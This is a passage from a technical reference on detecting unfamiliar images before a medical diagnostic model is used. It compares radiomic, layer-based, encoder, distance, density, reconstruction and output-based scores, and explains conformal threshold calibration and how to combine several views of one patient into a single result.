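Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices (tables of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets.

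A single patient's image has no standard deviation, so FRD can't check individual patients without modification. For single images, Konz and colleagues keep the 464 measurements but score an image by the ordinary distance from its feature vector to the average of the reference images' vectors. They compared these measurements with features from two neural networks, one trained on everyday photographs and the other on radiology images. The table gives the AUROC for each set of features.

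| Reference images | Unlike images | Radiomic measurements | Photograph network | Radiology network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI from GE scanners | Breast MRI from Siemens scanners | 100% | 43% | 35% |
| Brain MRI, T2 setting | Brain MRI, T1 setting | 76% | 91% | 64% |
| CT of the lower spine | MRI of the lower spine | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| MRI of the abdomen | CT of the abdomen | 100% | 94% | 99% |

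The breast result is the most impressive, because two experienced radiologists told Konz and colleagues that such scanner differences are hard to see. An early version of FRD, without the filtered images, reached only 60%, so the improvement probably came from the measurements of fine detail. Both networks did worse than chance, which means that Siemens images usually lay closer to the GE average than other GE images did. In the brain test, by contrast, the radiomic measurements did worse than the photograph network, even though radiologists can easily tell the T1 and T2 settings apart.

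Radiomic features are also sensitive to disease. In another experiment, distance from a set of healthy breast images separated unhealthy breasts from healthy ones with an AUROC of 95.0%. That could be useful for finding cancer, but if the reference images for a similarity check contain too few cancers, the check may flag the patients who most need the diagnostic model.

Each feature has a known meaning, so an engineer can see which ones set an image apart. Konz and colleagues found that 37 of about 500 features accounted for half of the total change when a translation model turned spinal MRI into CT-like images.

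### The diagnostic model's own layers

A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, and the output of any layer can serve as a feature vector. The diagnostic model's own features are the most relevant because the model relies on them. However, they can be used only if the manufacturer supplies the network or runs the check itself.

Each layer of a typical image network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps. Averaging each map to a single number gives a vector of manageable length but dilutes the signal from anything small in the image. For example, if a pacemaker raises 2 of the 49 values in a 7-by-7 map by 10, the map's average rises by only about 0.4.

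Researchers commonly measure this distance in the network's last hidden layer, just before the output. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, found that this can be a bad choice. They trained a ResNet18 network to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, then pasted grey squares or white rings onto new X-rays. The squares were easier to detect in the earlier layers and hard to detect in the last hidden one. The rings were easiest to detect at a different depth, and weighting the layers to suit one shape made the other harder to detect.

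They then repeated the test with real differences. They trained one set of networks to recognise fluid around the lungs in patients without support devices, and tested whether the networks could be used to pick out patients with pacemakers. They trained another set on the same task using only men, and tested whether those networks could be used to pick out women. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for the ResNet18 networks.

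| Layers used | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| All layers, equally weighted | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| All except the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The best layer was number 51 for pacemakers and number 44 for women, counting every operation in the network as a layer. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures in small areas, and later ones combine these into larger structures. By the last hidden layer, training has favoured features that separate the diagnoses, so a network trained without pacemakers may not preserve a pacemaker's outline that far. Different kinds of unfamiliar image therefore stand out at different depths, and a layer that is ideal for one kind can be nearly useless for another.

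A hospital can't choose the best layer as Anthony and Kamnitsas did, because they used the pacemaker and female images to find it. They suggest running several detectors at different depths instead. With four detectors and a threshold tuned for each, they reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% on pacemakers and women together, compared with 68.1% for the best single weighted score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unlike images flagged and the share of familiar images passed. They tuned the thresholds on the same kinds of unlike image, so a hospital should expect less than 71.4%.

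The best layer to use also varies in newer networks. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that in a medical model trained on images and text, the best depth depended on the type of imaging, with early layers working best for microscope slides, where fine texture matters. On everyday photographs, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that some test sets stood out most in the final layer and others, including one of textures, in earlier layers. The best layers can differ even between two versions of the same design. When *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) identified the most useful layers after the fact, they were often early or middle ones in one version but mostly late ones in the other.

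Some methods choose layers without needing examples of unlike images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) uses an entropy-based measure to find the layers that add the most information to one another. This selection raised accuracy by up to 10% on far-OOD benchmarks and by over 7% on near-OOD ones. Choosing layers this way is more realistic than tuning on known pacemakers, but it can't guarantee that the chosen layers will respond to an unfamiliar implant.

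### General pretrained encoders

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a feature vector. Developers can train one on a large collection of varied images, freeze its parameters and use it for many purposes. This would suit a service like DSA, because the vendor could use one encoder for every device. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that large-scale pretraining greatly improves even simple OOD scores.

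Results on medical images are mixed. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) used a frozen general-purpose encoder to distinguish children's chest X-rays from adult ones. Six scores that measured distance or reconstruction error had AUROCs between 90.6% and 94.0%, but the children's images came from a different collection, so differences between hospitals may have made the task easier. When the task was to distinguish one broad group of skin lesions from a reference set of another, no method reached 60%.

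These encoders are also weak on small details. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tested six frozen encoders on X-rays with calcifications, nodules and masses. With the single vector that summarises the whole image, the AUROC was up to 24.3 percentage points lower for small lesions than for large ones. The encoders still kept some information about small lesions in the vectors for individual patches of the image. Using only the vectors from the patches around a lesion brought the AUROC to at least 89.9% for every encoder and type of lesion.

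That test involved recognising lesions, but a check that uses the summary vector could plausibly miss a small implant for the same reason. The check could compare patches instead, but it would have to score all of them because the implant's location wouldn't be known in advance, and each extra patch adds another chance of a false alarm. If an image has 200 patches and each independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of ordinary images would have at least one.

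Pretraining on medical images does not always help. In Konz and colleagues' tests, the network trained on radiology images did slightly worse on average than the one trained on photographs (74% versus 79%).

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats all features alike, but some vary much more than others among the reference images. Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring each difference relative to the normal variation. For a new feature vector z, the usual score is

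s(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average vector of the reference images with diagnosis c and Σ_c is their covariance matrix. The score is the squared distance to the nearest diagnosis.

Suppose there is one diagnosis and two unrelated features, with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula then divides each squared difference by that feature's variance.

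| New image | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3²/4 = 2.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5²/0.25 = 9 |

If both features follow a normal distribution, 95% of familiar images score below 5.99. The image at (0, 1.5) is therefore the outlier, even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance. Its second feature is three standard deviations from the mean, while the other image's first feature is only one and a half standard deviations away.

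The covariance matrix also accounts for features that rise and fall together, such as the width of the chest and the width of the heart. If each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an image at (1, 1), with both a little wider than average, has a squared distance of 1.05. An image at (1, −1), with a wide chest and a narrow heart, has a squared distance of 20 because that combination is rare.

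The developer needs to send only the averages and covariance matrices, and the hospital's computer can calculate the score almost instantly. Estimating the matrices is harder because a covariance matrix has 73,920 distinct entries with 384 features and 295,296 with 768, but the skin-image test had only 1,535 reference images. Di Salvo and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance generally became less accurate when they switched from a 384-feature encoder to a 768-feature one, and they suspect that unreliable covariance estimates were the cause.

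There are several partial remedies:

- Ignoring the correlations leaves one variance per feature to estimate. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, do this with 1,792 features. The cost is that the images at (1, 1) and (1, −1) would both score 2.
- Scaling every feature vector to the same length removes variation in overall magnitude. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) does this, and measures the distance only to the class that the model predicts.
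- Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the average of all the reference images, so variation shared by every diagnosis counts for less. According to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), it helps most with near-OOD images.

None of these removes the assumption that the images with each diagnosis form a single cloud around their average, so a gap between two scanners' images can still go unnoticed.

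### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score compares the new image with individual reference images, so it assumes nothing about the shape of the cloud. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes it, the software first scales all feature vectors to length 1. It then sorts the reference images by their distance from the new one and takes the distance to the k-th nearest:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

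This example skips the scaling to keep the arithmetic simple. Six reference images form two groups, one at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other at (6, 8), (7, 8) and (6, 9). Image A, at (3, 4), lies between the groups. Its distances to the six images are 5, 4.47, 4.24, 5, 5.66 and 5.83, so with k = 2 its score is 4.47, the second-smallest distance. Image B, at (6, 8.5), lies inside the second group. Its two nearest neighbours are both 0.5 away, so its score is 0.5.

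| New image | Distance to second-nearest neighbour | Squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| A, between the groups | 4.47 | 0.02 |
| B, inside a group | 0.5 | 1.36 |

Mahalanobis distance with a single mean ranks the new images in the wrong order because A is close to the average of all six reference images. Using a separate mean for each group would solve the problem if the groups were two diagnoses, but not if they were two scanners that the developer hadn't labelled.

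A larger k protects against mistakes in the reference images but makes small groups look unfamiliar. With k = 1, one stray knee X-ray in a chest collection is enough to make other knee X-rays look familiar. With k = 50, if a collection includes only 20 teenagers, a new teenager's score depends on the distance to an adult's image.

The method needs the vector for every reference image, which developers may refuse to share. Speed is less of a problem, because comparing one 512-number vector with 100,000 others takes about 51 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. With hundreds of features, the nearest and farthest reference images can also be at similar distances from the new image, which makes the ranking less informative.

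The evidence is mixed on which distance is better. *COMBOOD* (2026) found nearest-neighbour distance faster and more accurate than Mahalanobis distance on features from the next-to-last layer, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Di Salvo and colleagues, comparing children's and adults' X-rays, found that a version of Mahalanobis distance with scaled vectors did slightly better than nearest-neighbour distance (93.1% against 90.6%). The features and images used probably matter more than the distance formula.

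Parts of DSA are nearest-neighbour measures. Its similarity to the closest test image is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, and its percentage of highly similar training images is the share that lie within a fixed distance. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so Coleman's cosine similarity would rank neighbours in the same order as distance does. A general encoder with a nearest-neighbour search would therefore be a natural way to build a first version.

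### Density models

A density model uses the reference images to estimate how probable a new image x is, and −log p(x) can serve as the OOD score. A Gaussian mixture is a simple density model that adds together several bell-shaped distributions over the feature vectors. With one distribution for each group, it would correctly treat image A as unlikely.

A normalizing flow is a more powerful kind, which can work on the pixels directly. It is a network that developers train to convert reference images into random noise of a known distribution, by steps that it can also run backwards. The probability of an image follows from

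log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where f(x) is the noise that corresponds to the image and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f. The second term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

Training a normalizing flow requires no diagnoses, and the flow computes an image's probability exactly. But it often assigns higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tested GLOW, a well-known flow, on six medical collections. Its average AUROC for far-OOD images was 35.4%, well below the 50% expected by chance, and its AUROC with COVID-19 images as the reference was 9.0%.

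The most probable point in a distribution need not be a typical one. Suppose images have 1,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The density is highest where all the features are 0, but a typical image has a squared distance of about 1,000 from that point, and almost no images come near it. An image exactly at the centre would be very unusual, yet it would get the lowest possible OOD score. Nearly featureless pictures may get low scores for a similar reason.

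One remedy is to check whether an image is typical rather than probable, for example by measuring how steeply the log-probability changes around it. With 1,000 features, the steepness is zero at the centre and about 32 for a typical image. In Abdi and colleagues' tests, a score of this kind raised the average far-OOD AUROC to 86.2%, though the AUROC on the COVID-19 collection was still only 57.3%.

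### Reconstruction and diffusion

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. If developers train it only on reference images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The usual score is the squared size of the error,

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x̂ is the rebuilt image. Training needs images but no diagnoses. The weakness is that a capable network may rebuild an unfamiliar image accurately as well, in which case the check passes it.

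Di Salvo and colleagues apply the idea to feature vectors. Their small autoencoder compresses each vector of 384 numbers to 128 and rebuilds it, leaving an error r for every feature. They argue that the usual score wastes information by treating all errors alike. Some features are hard to rebuild even for familiar images, while others normally come back almost perfectly, so a small error in one of those is more suspicious. Their method, MaRS, therefore scores the errors with Mahalanobis distance:

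s(x) = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r.

This works like the two-feature example, but with errors instead of features. On microscope images, fewer than a third of the directions contained over 90% of the variation in familiar images' errors, and unfamiliar images stood out most in the other directions. Changing the score raised the autoencoder's average AUROC from 81.6% to 86.0%. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the feature vectors, with their lengths scaled, reached 85.3%, so the autoencoder added less than one percentage point. Its more practical benefit is that it needs no diagnostic labels. It also lost less accuracy when the feature vectors were longer.

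Diffusion models can also reconstruct an image. Developers train a network to estimate the noise added to images. The check adds noise to the patient's image, removes it step by step and compares the result with the original. Abdi and colleagues timed one such method at 940 milliseconds per image on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, because it runs the network 100 times. Diffusion models share the main weakness of autoencoders, and they also need the right amount of added noise.

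Their own method skips the reconstruction. It adds noise in only five steps and records the network's estimate, ε, at each. In outline, it calculates

a(x) = ‖Σ ε‖ + ‖Σ ∂ε/∂t‖,

which combines the size of the summed estimates with the size of their summed changes between steps. The check then looks up how common that value is among familiar images, since an unusually low value can be as suspicious as a high one. This takes 55 milliseconds.

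With one network trained on a large medical collection, this method had an average AUROC of 93.7% on far-OOD images, but only 70.7% with the COVID-19 images as the reference. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the training images. When Abdi and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar types of blood cell was 59.7%, compared with 89.6% after training on microscope images of tissue. They also shrank every image to 128 by 128 pixels. Hospital X-rays are far larger, so the method's speed and accuracy may differ on full-size images.

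### Scores from the model's output

The cheapest scores use only the diagnostic model's answer. One is 1 minus the highest probability that the model gives to any finding:

s(x) = 1 − max p_c.

This score is high when the model gives every possible answer a low probability, which can be misleading for healthy patients. If a model lists only diseases, all its probabilities for a healthy chest should be low, and the patient would be wrongly marked as unfamiliar. Almughamisi and colleagues' chest model includes "no finding" among its 15 possible answers, so a healthy chest can still get a high probability.

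The energy score uses the raw values z_c that the model converts into probabilities:

s(x) = −T log Σ exp(z_c/T).

T is a constant, usually 1. The energy score's advantage is clearest in models whose probabilities add up to 1. Such a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.88 whether the raw values are (2, 0) or (12, 10), because the probability depends only on their difference. With T = 1, the energy scores are −2.13 and −12.13. The image that produced (2, 0) is more suspicious because its raw values are much lower.

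Almughamisi and colleagues ran their model on an X-ray of a foot, and it output "no finding". The table shows the results of four scores on this image and how well each score separated 400 limb X-rays from 400 chest X-rays. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty and is highest when every probability is 0.5.

| Score | Foot X-ray | Threshold | Flagged? | AUROC, limbs against chests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
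| 1 − maximum probability | 0.459 | 0.232 | Yes | 96.4% |
| Average entropy | 0.262 | 0.300 | No | 96.5% |
| Energy | −0.94 | −1.60 | Yes | 96.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.7 | 55.6 | Yes | 99.1% |

Output-based scores do well here because a foot is so unlike a chest, but they do much worse on subtler differences. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's tests with ResNet18, maximum probability had an AUROC of 58.4% for pacemakers and 57.0% for women, not far above chance. Output-based scores also require the diagnostic model to run first.

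### Choosing a combination

No study has compared all these methods on the same patients, so the table below lists them as starting points and does not rank them. Most hospitals will probably narrow the choice first by whether they can access the reference images, and then by accuracy.

| What is available | Suitable images | Features and score | Computing needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
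| Only the diagnostic model's raw outputs | Any type, for gross mismatches such as a wrong body part | Energy | Almost none | Subtle differences |
| The diagnostic model, plus averages and covariances from the developer | X-rays, with many reference images per diagnosis | Several layers, Mahalanobis distance | Very little | Several distinct groups within a diagnosis |
| Reference vectors, or a check that the developer hosts | X-rays from varied scanners and patients | General encoder, nearest neighbours | Under a second on an ordinary computer | Small objects, unless it compares patches |
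| Reference scans, but no graphics processor | 3D scans, especially CT | Histogram, Mahalanobis distance | Little | Changes in arrangement |
| Reference scans from known scanners | MRI, for scanner differences | Radiomic measurements, distance from the average | Little | Some obvious changes of setting |
| Unlabelled reference images and time to train a small network | X-rays and microscope images | General encoder, autoencoder errors with Mahalanobis distance | Moderate for training, little per image | Small gain over simpler scores |
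| A large, similar medical collection and a powerful graphics processor | Small images, so far | Diffusion with a few noise steps | Heavy for training, about 55 milliseconds per image | Unproven at hospital resolution |

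## Setting the threshold and giving each patient one result

An OOD score has no fixed scale. The foot X-ray's Mahalanobis score of 71.7 was high for that model, but the same score could be ordinary with another encoder. A new score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of images that belong with the reference images. Calibration means using those scores to set the threshold.

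### Why calibration needs separate images

The calibration images should come from the same kinds of patients and scanners as the reference images, but they must not include any image used to fit the score, because those images get scores that are too low. This is clearest in a nearest-neighbour search with k = 1, where each reference image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0. A threshold based on these scores would flag every new patient.

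Mahalanobis distance has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Suppose a developer estimates one mean and one covariance matrix from 1,535 images with 384 features each. The squared distances of those same images average 384, regardless of their content. If the features follow a normal distribution, new images from the same population average about 513, because the matrix partly reflects chance variation in the first group. A threshold that passes 95% of the fitted images would therefore flag nearly all new ones.

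Patients whose images were used to fit or tune a score can easily end up in the calibration group by accident. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) tests ways to tell genuine chest X-rays from computer-generated ones, using 3,000 genuine images for calibration. An audit found that images from 58 of the calibration patients had already been used to fit an early version of the score, and images from another 28 had been used to tune it. The researchers removed all 86 patients.

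A diagnostic model's test data would be a natural calibration set, but Digital Similarity Analysis would need a third set because it already uses the test images for comparison. If images are scarce, a developer can use cross-validation, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes. The developer splits the images into, say, ten groups and fits the score ten times, each time using nine groups and then scoring the tenth. This makes better use of the images but takes more computing, and its guarantees are generally weaker than those of a separate calibration set.

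### The conformal p-value

A simple way to calibrate is to rank the new image's score among the calibration scores. With n calibration images, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

For example, if there are 199 calibration images and 3 of them score at least as high as the new image, the p-value is 4/200 = 0.02. A check with a 5% limit flags every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less, so it would flag this one.

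If the new image comes from the same population as the 199 calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. Images in the top ten places are flagged, so the new image has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of being flagged. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score, provided that the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

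The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration images. Many more are desirable, because the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and a hospital has to live with one of them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of the actual false-flag rate for a single calibration set. If scores never tie, it is

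Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ),

where ℓ is (n + 1) times the chosen limit, rounded down. The table applies this formula to a 5% limit.

| Calibration images | Smallest possible p-value | Range that contains the actual false-flag rate for 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 199 | 0.005 | 2.8% to 7.8% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 4,999 | 0.0002 | 4.5% to 5.5% |

About 1,000 calibration images therefore seem a reasonable target for a 5% limit. Stricter limits require more, because fewer calibration images lie beyond the threshold. Bates and colleagues note that with a 1% limit, the actual rate could exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 images. They also offer a correction that raises the p-values enough to be valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 images, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the check flags fewer images, whether or not they resemble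 the model's data.

### What the limit does not cover

The limit applies only to familiar images and doesn't guarantee that the check will catch unfamiliar ones. A check that gave every image a random score would flag 5% of familiar images, as intended, but also only 5% of unfamiliar ones, such as images of knees.

The limit can also fail within a group of patients, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) points out. If 95% of a hospital's patients have a false-flag rate of 4% and the other 5% have a rate of 24%, the overall rate is still 5%. One remedy is to rank each patient only against calibration images from the same group. The limit then holds in each group, but every group needs enough calibration images. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* uses a related approach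 for mouse livers, with a separate threshold for each type of tissue, because typical scores differ so much between types.

False flags can also become more common when patients come from a group the developer left out. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, tested this on CT scans of lung cancer. They grouped the scans by reconstruction kernel, the setting that makes a CT image smoother or sharper, and fitted their check with one group left out at a time. When they left out the smoothest group, the check flagged about 43% of its scans, compared with under 4% for each of the other two. They suspect that other differences between the scans contributed. Their check used a fixed threshold, but a conformal one would not have covered the missing group either.

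The developer's images are a better basis for the threshold than the hospital's own, because the check is meant to compare patients with the development data. Calibrating on the hospital's own patients could avoid such surprises, and Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can calibrate a check that someone else has fitted. But if the hospital's scanner is unlike any in the developer's data, all the local calibration images would have high scores, the threshold would rise to match, and the check would pass nearly everyone. The hospital can still run its own images through the check beforehand to see how many flags to expect.

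### How many flags are right

Even a well-calibrated check can produce mostly false flags if few patients have images outside the range of the reference images. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients do, and the threshold passes 95% of the other 980. The check then raises 49 false flags and at most 20 correct ones, however good its score is.

| FPR95 | Outside images caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
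|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 8 of 20 | 49 | 14% |
| 5% | 19 of 20 | 49 | 28% |

The 60.5% is Wagner and colleagues' figure for pacemakers on chest X-rays, and the 5% is their average for microscope images from different medical applications. As explained earlier, they seem to have set the threshold to catch 95% of unlike images instead. If so, the pacemaker check would catch 19 of the 20 but raise 593 false flags, and only 3% of its flags would be correct. The other row would stay the same.

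The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common outside images are. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were outside, a check with an FPR95 of 5% would raise 190 true flags and 40 false ones, so 83% would be correct. Header rules lower the share because they remove some outside images before the comparison. If they had already removed ten of the original 20 outside patients, the image comparison would still raise 49 false flags but have only ten outside images left to catch. A hospital should therefore judge the two steps together rather than count the lower share against the header rules.

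A hospital that could wait for results could directly limit the share of flags that are false by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which both Bates and colleagues and Hennhöfer and colleagues discuss. To keep that share at or below α on average, the procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m patients from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k patients. With 100 scans and α = 20%, a single unusual scan would need a p-value of 0.002 or less, which requires at least 499 calibration images. The procedure might suit an overnight batch of routine scans, but it suits a check before use less well because one patient's flag depends on who else is in the batch. Versions that handle patients one at a time exist, but they flag fewer patients.

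### From several images to one result

Many examinations produce more than one image, but the physician needs one result for the patient. A standard screening mammogram has four views, a CT scan has dozens or hundreds of slices, and software cuts a pathology slide into thousands of tiles.

If the check flags a patient whenever it flags any one of their views, the chance of a false flag grows with the number of views, as it does with the number of patches in one image. With four independent views and a 5% false-flag rate for each, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. In the illustration above, the check would falsely flag 182 of the 980 familiar patients instead of 49. Views of the same patient are rarely independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is hard to calculate.

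The solution is to combine each patient's scores before calibrating. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026), a particle-physics paper, takes the highest score from all regions of a detector image and ranks it against the highest scores of the calibration images. This accounts for the number of regions and the correlation between them. A hospital would likewise take each patient's highest score, so 199 calibration patients with four views each would give 199 scores, not 796. If some scans have 60 slices and others 600, the longer scans have more chances of a high score, so it would make sense to calibrate long and short scans separately.

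The rule for combining slice scores into one patient result affects which differences the check detects. The table shows three invented CT scans of 100 slices each, in which an ordinary slice scores 10.

| Rule | Implant: 3 slices score 50 | New scanner: all slices score 16 | Ordinary scan with one noisy slice that scores 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 50 | 16 | 50 |
| Mean | 11.2 | 16 | 10.4 |
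| Mean of the ten highest | 22 | 16 | 14 |
| Share of slices above 30 | 3% | 0% | 1% |

The highest score can't distinguish the implant from noise. The mean detects the new scanner but hides the implant almost completely. Averaging the ten highest scores works for both in this example, but ten makes sense only if the unusual part fills roughly ten slices. The developer could also run two rules side by side, provided the combined result is calibrated.

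### Local differences in CT scans

In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) divided each chest CT into overlapping 3D patches, calculated a Mahalanobis distance for each patch, and averaged the result over every voxel (a 3D pixel) to get one score per scan. Averaging works better for differences that affect the whole scan than for small, local ones.

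Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan average over a smaller area. Their check, which works with a model that outlines lung tumours, takes four cubes from the scan, each about 13 centimetres wide, at random positions around the tissue the model marked as tumour. For each cube, it averages the features from five stages of the model's network and passes them to a random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees that vote on whether the scan is unlike the reference. The scan's result is the mean of the forest's four outputs, one per cube.

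The forest learns from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar scans, and about 20 of each were enough for good results. The table compares the forest's AUROC with that of Mahalanobis distance on the same network's features. In the last two rows, neither method had any examples of the condition, and the forest's result is the average of four forests trained on other conditions.

| Unlike scans | Random forest | Mahalanobis distance |
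|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lung | 95.8% | 87.3% |
| Chest scans of COVID-negative patients | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| Kidney cancer | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Healthy pancreas | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Chest scans of COVID-positive patients | 94.7% | 71.2% |
| Breast cancer | 97.3% | 96.4% |

The forest does better partly because it is given examples of the condition it has to detect. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan withheld those examples, its AUROC fell to 91.2% for blood clots and 91.0% for COVID-negative patients, still better than Mahalanobis distance.

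Placing the cubes around the suspected tumour helped a little. For blood clots, four cubes at random places in the scan gave an AUROC of 93.7%. Results were unstable with one cube, and adding more than four improved them little or not at all.

When the marked tissue measured under 4.3 cubic centimetres, the four-forest version still missed 69% of scans with blood clots and 54% of scans from COVID-negative patients. Tissue of that size fills at most 0.2% of a cube, so averaging probably dilutes its effect on the result, although Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan did not test this explanation. Small marks did not matter for scans of other body parts, because everything around them was unfamiliar too.

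If the model marks no tumour, there is nowhere to place the cubes. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tried giving such scans the maximum score of 1. This raised the AUROC for COVID-negative patients to 95.4% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the lung cancer scans. But all their familiar patients had confirmed tumours. In a screening programme, most patients have none, so the same rule would flag many patients in whom the model had correctly found no tumour.

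### Local differences in pathology slides

Pathology slides pose the opposite problem, because much of an ordinary slide is irrelevant to the diagnosis. One slide can include tumour, healthy tissue, fat and scar-like tissue, so a check that judged each slide by its most unusual tile might flag nearly all of them.

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each slide by its most familiar tiles. The method builds a typical feature vector for each known diagnosis by averaging the vector of a written description with that of one example slide. For each diagnosis, it then averages the similarity of the ten closest tiles, and the highest average becomes the slide's score. A low score means that even the closest tissue on the slide matches no known diagnosis. In a test on rare brain cancers, using ten tiles worked better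 than using 1, 5, 50 or 100.

This rule can pass a slide that contains an unfamiliar cancer if the slide also contains a familiar one, because the ten best tiles can all come from the familiar cancer. Kahya and colleagues observe that slides can mix familiar and unfamiliar tissue, but they label each slide as a whole in their tests, so the results don't show how often such mixed slides pass.

They also tested a version in which an encoder turns the entire slide into one feature vector. The table gives the AUROC of both versions when the known diagnoses were the two most common types of lung cancer.

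| Unlike slides | One vector for the slide | Ten best-matching tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 86.6% |
| Colon cancer | 98.7% | 81.2% |

Kahya and colleagues suggest that single tiles lack the wider context needed to detect subtle differences. That is plausible, but the two versions also use different encoders, so the combining rule may not explain the difference in their results. The whole-slide version did better than all 40 other methods they tested. Its weakest result in lung tissue was for rare lung cancers (87.0%), compared with over 97% for non-cancerous conditions.

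Another option is to keep the local results. The mouse-liver system in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* marks each pixel as healthy, a known disease or unfamiliar, and shows the pathologist the map. It labelled 89.4% of the unfamiliar findings correctly. A similarity check could also attach a map to its single result, so the physician can see whether the unusual part of the image is near the finding in question.

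### Yes or no, or a graded result

A yes/no flag is easy to act on and audit, but it gives an image just above the threshold the same result as one far above it, such as a knee image. A graded result distinguishes them. The p-value is a convenient grade because it is easy to interpret. At p = 0.02, about 2% of familiar images look at least this unusual. This does not mean that the image has a 2% chance of being familiar; in the illustration, most flagged images were familiar.

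A small calibration set limits how finely p-values can grade images. With 199 calibration images, a knee image and a slightly unusual chest image could both get the lowest possible p-value, 0.005, so the raw score is still needed to tell them apart. Two thresholds would be a practical compromise. Among 980 familiar patients, a 5% threshold would put a note on about 49 results, and a 1% threshold would put a stronger warning on about ten of those. No study described here has tested whether physicians make better decisions with such grades than with a plain flag.

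### Choosing the threshold by cost or by workload

A 5% limit is a convention. A hospital could instead base the threshold on how many flags its staff can review, or on the harm of missing an outside image. The invented scores from the start of this reference (twenty adults at 2 to 40, and five children at 21, 35, 39, 50 and 60) show how the two approaches differ. The table applies the resulting rates to 1,000 patients, 20 of them children, and assumes each flag takes three minutes to review.

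| Threshold | Children missed | False flags | All flags | Time to review them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 8 | 49 | 61 | 3 hours |
| 34 | 4 | 147 | 163 | 8 hours |
| 20 | 0 | 490 | 510 | 26 hours |

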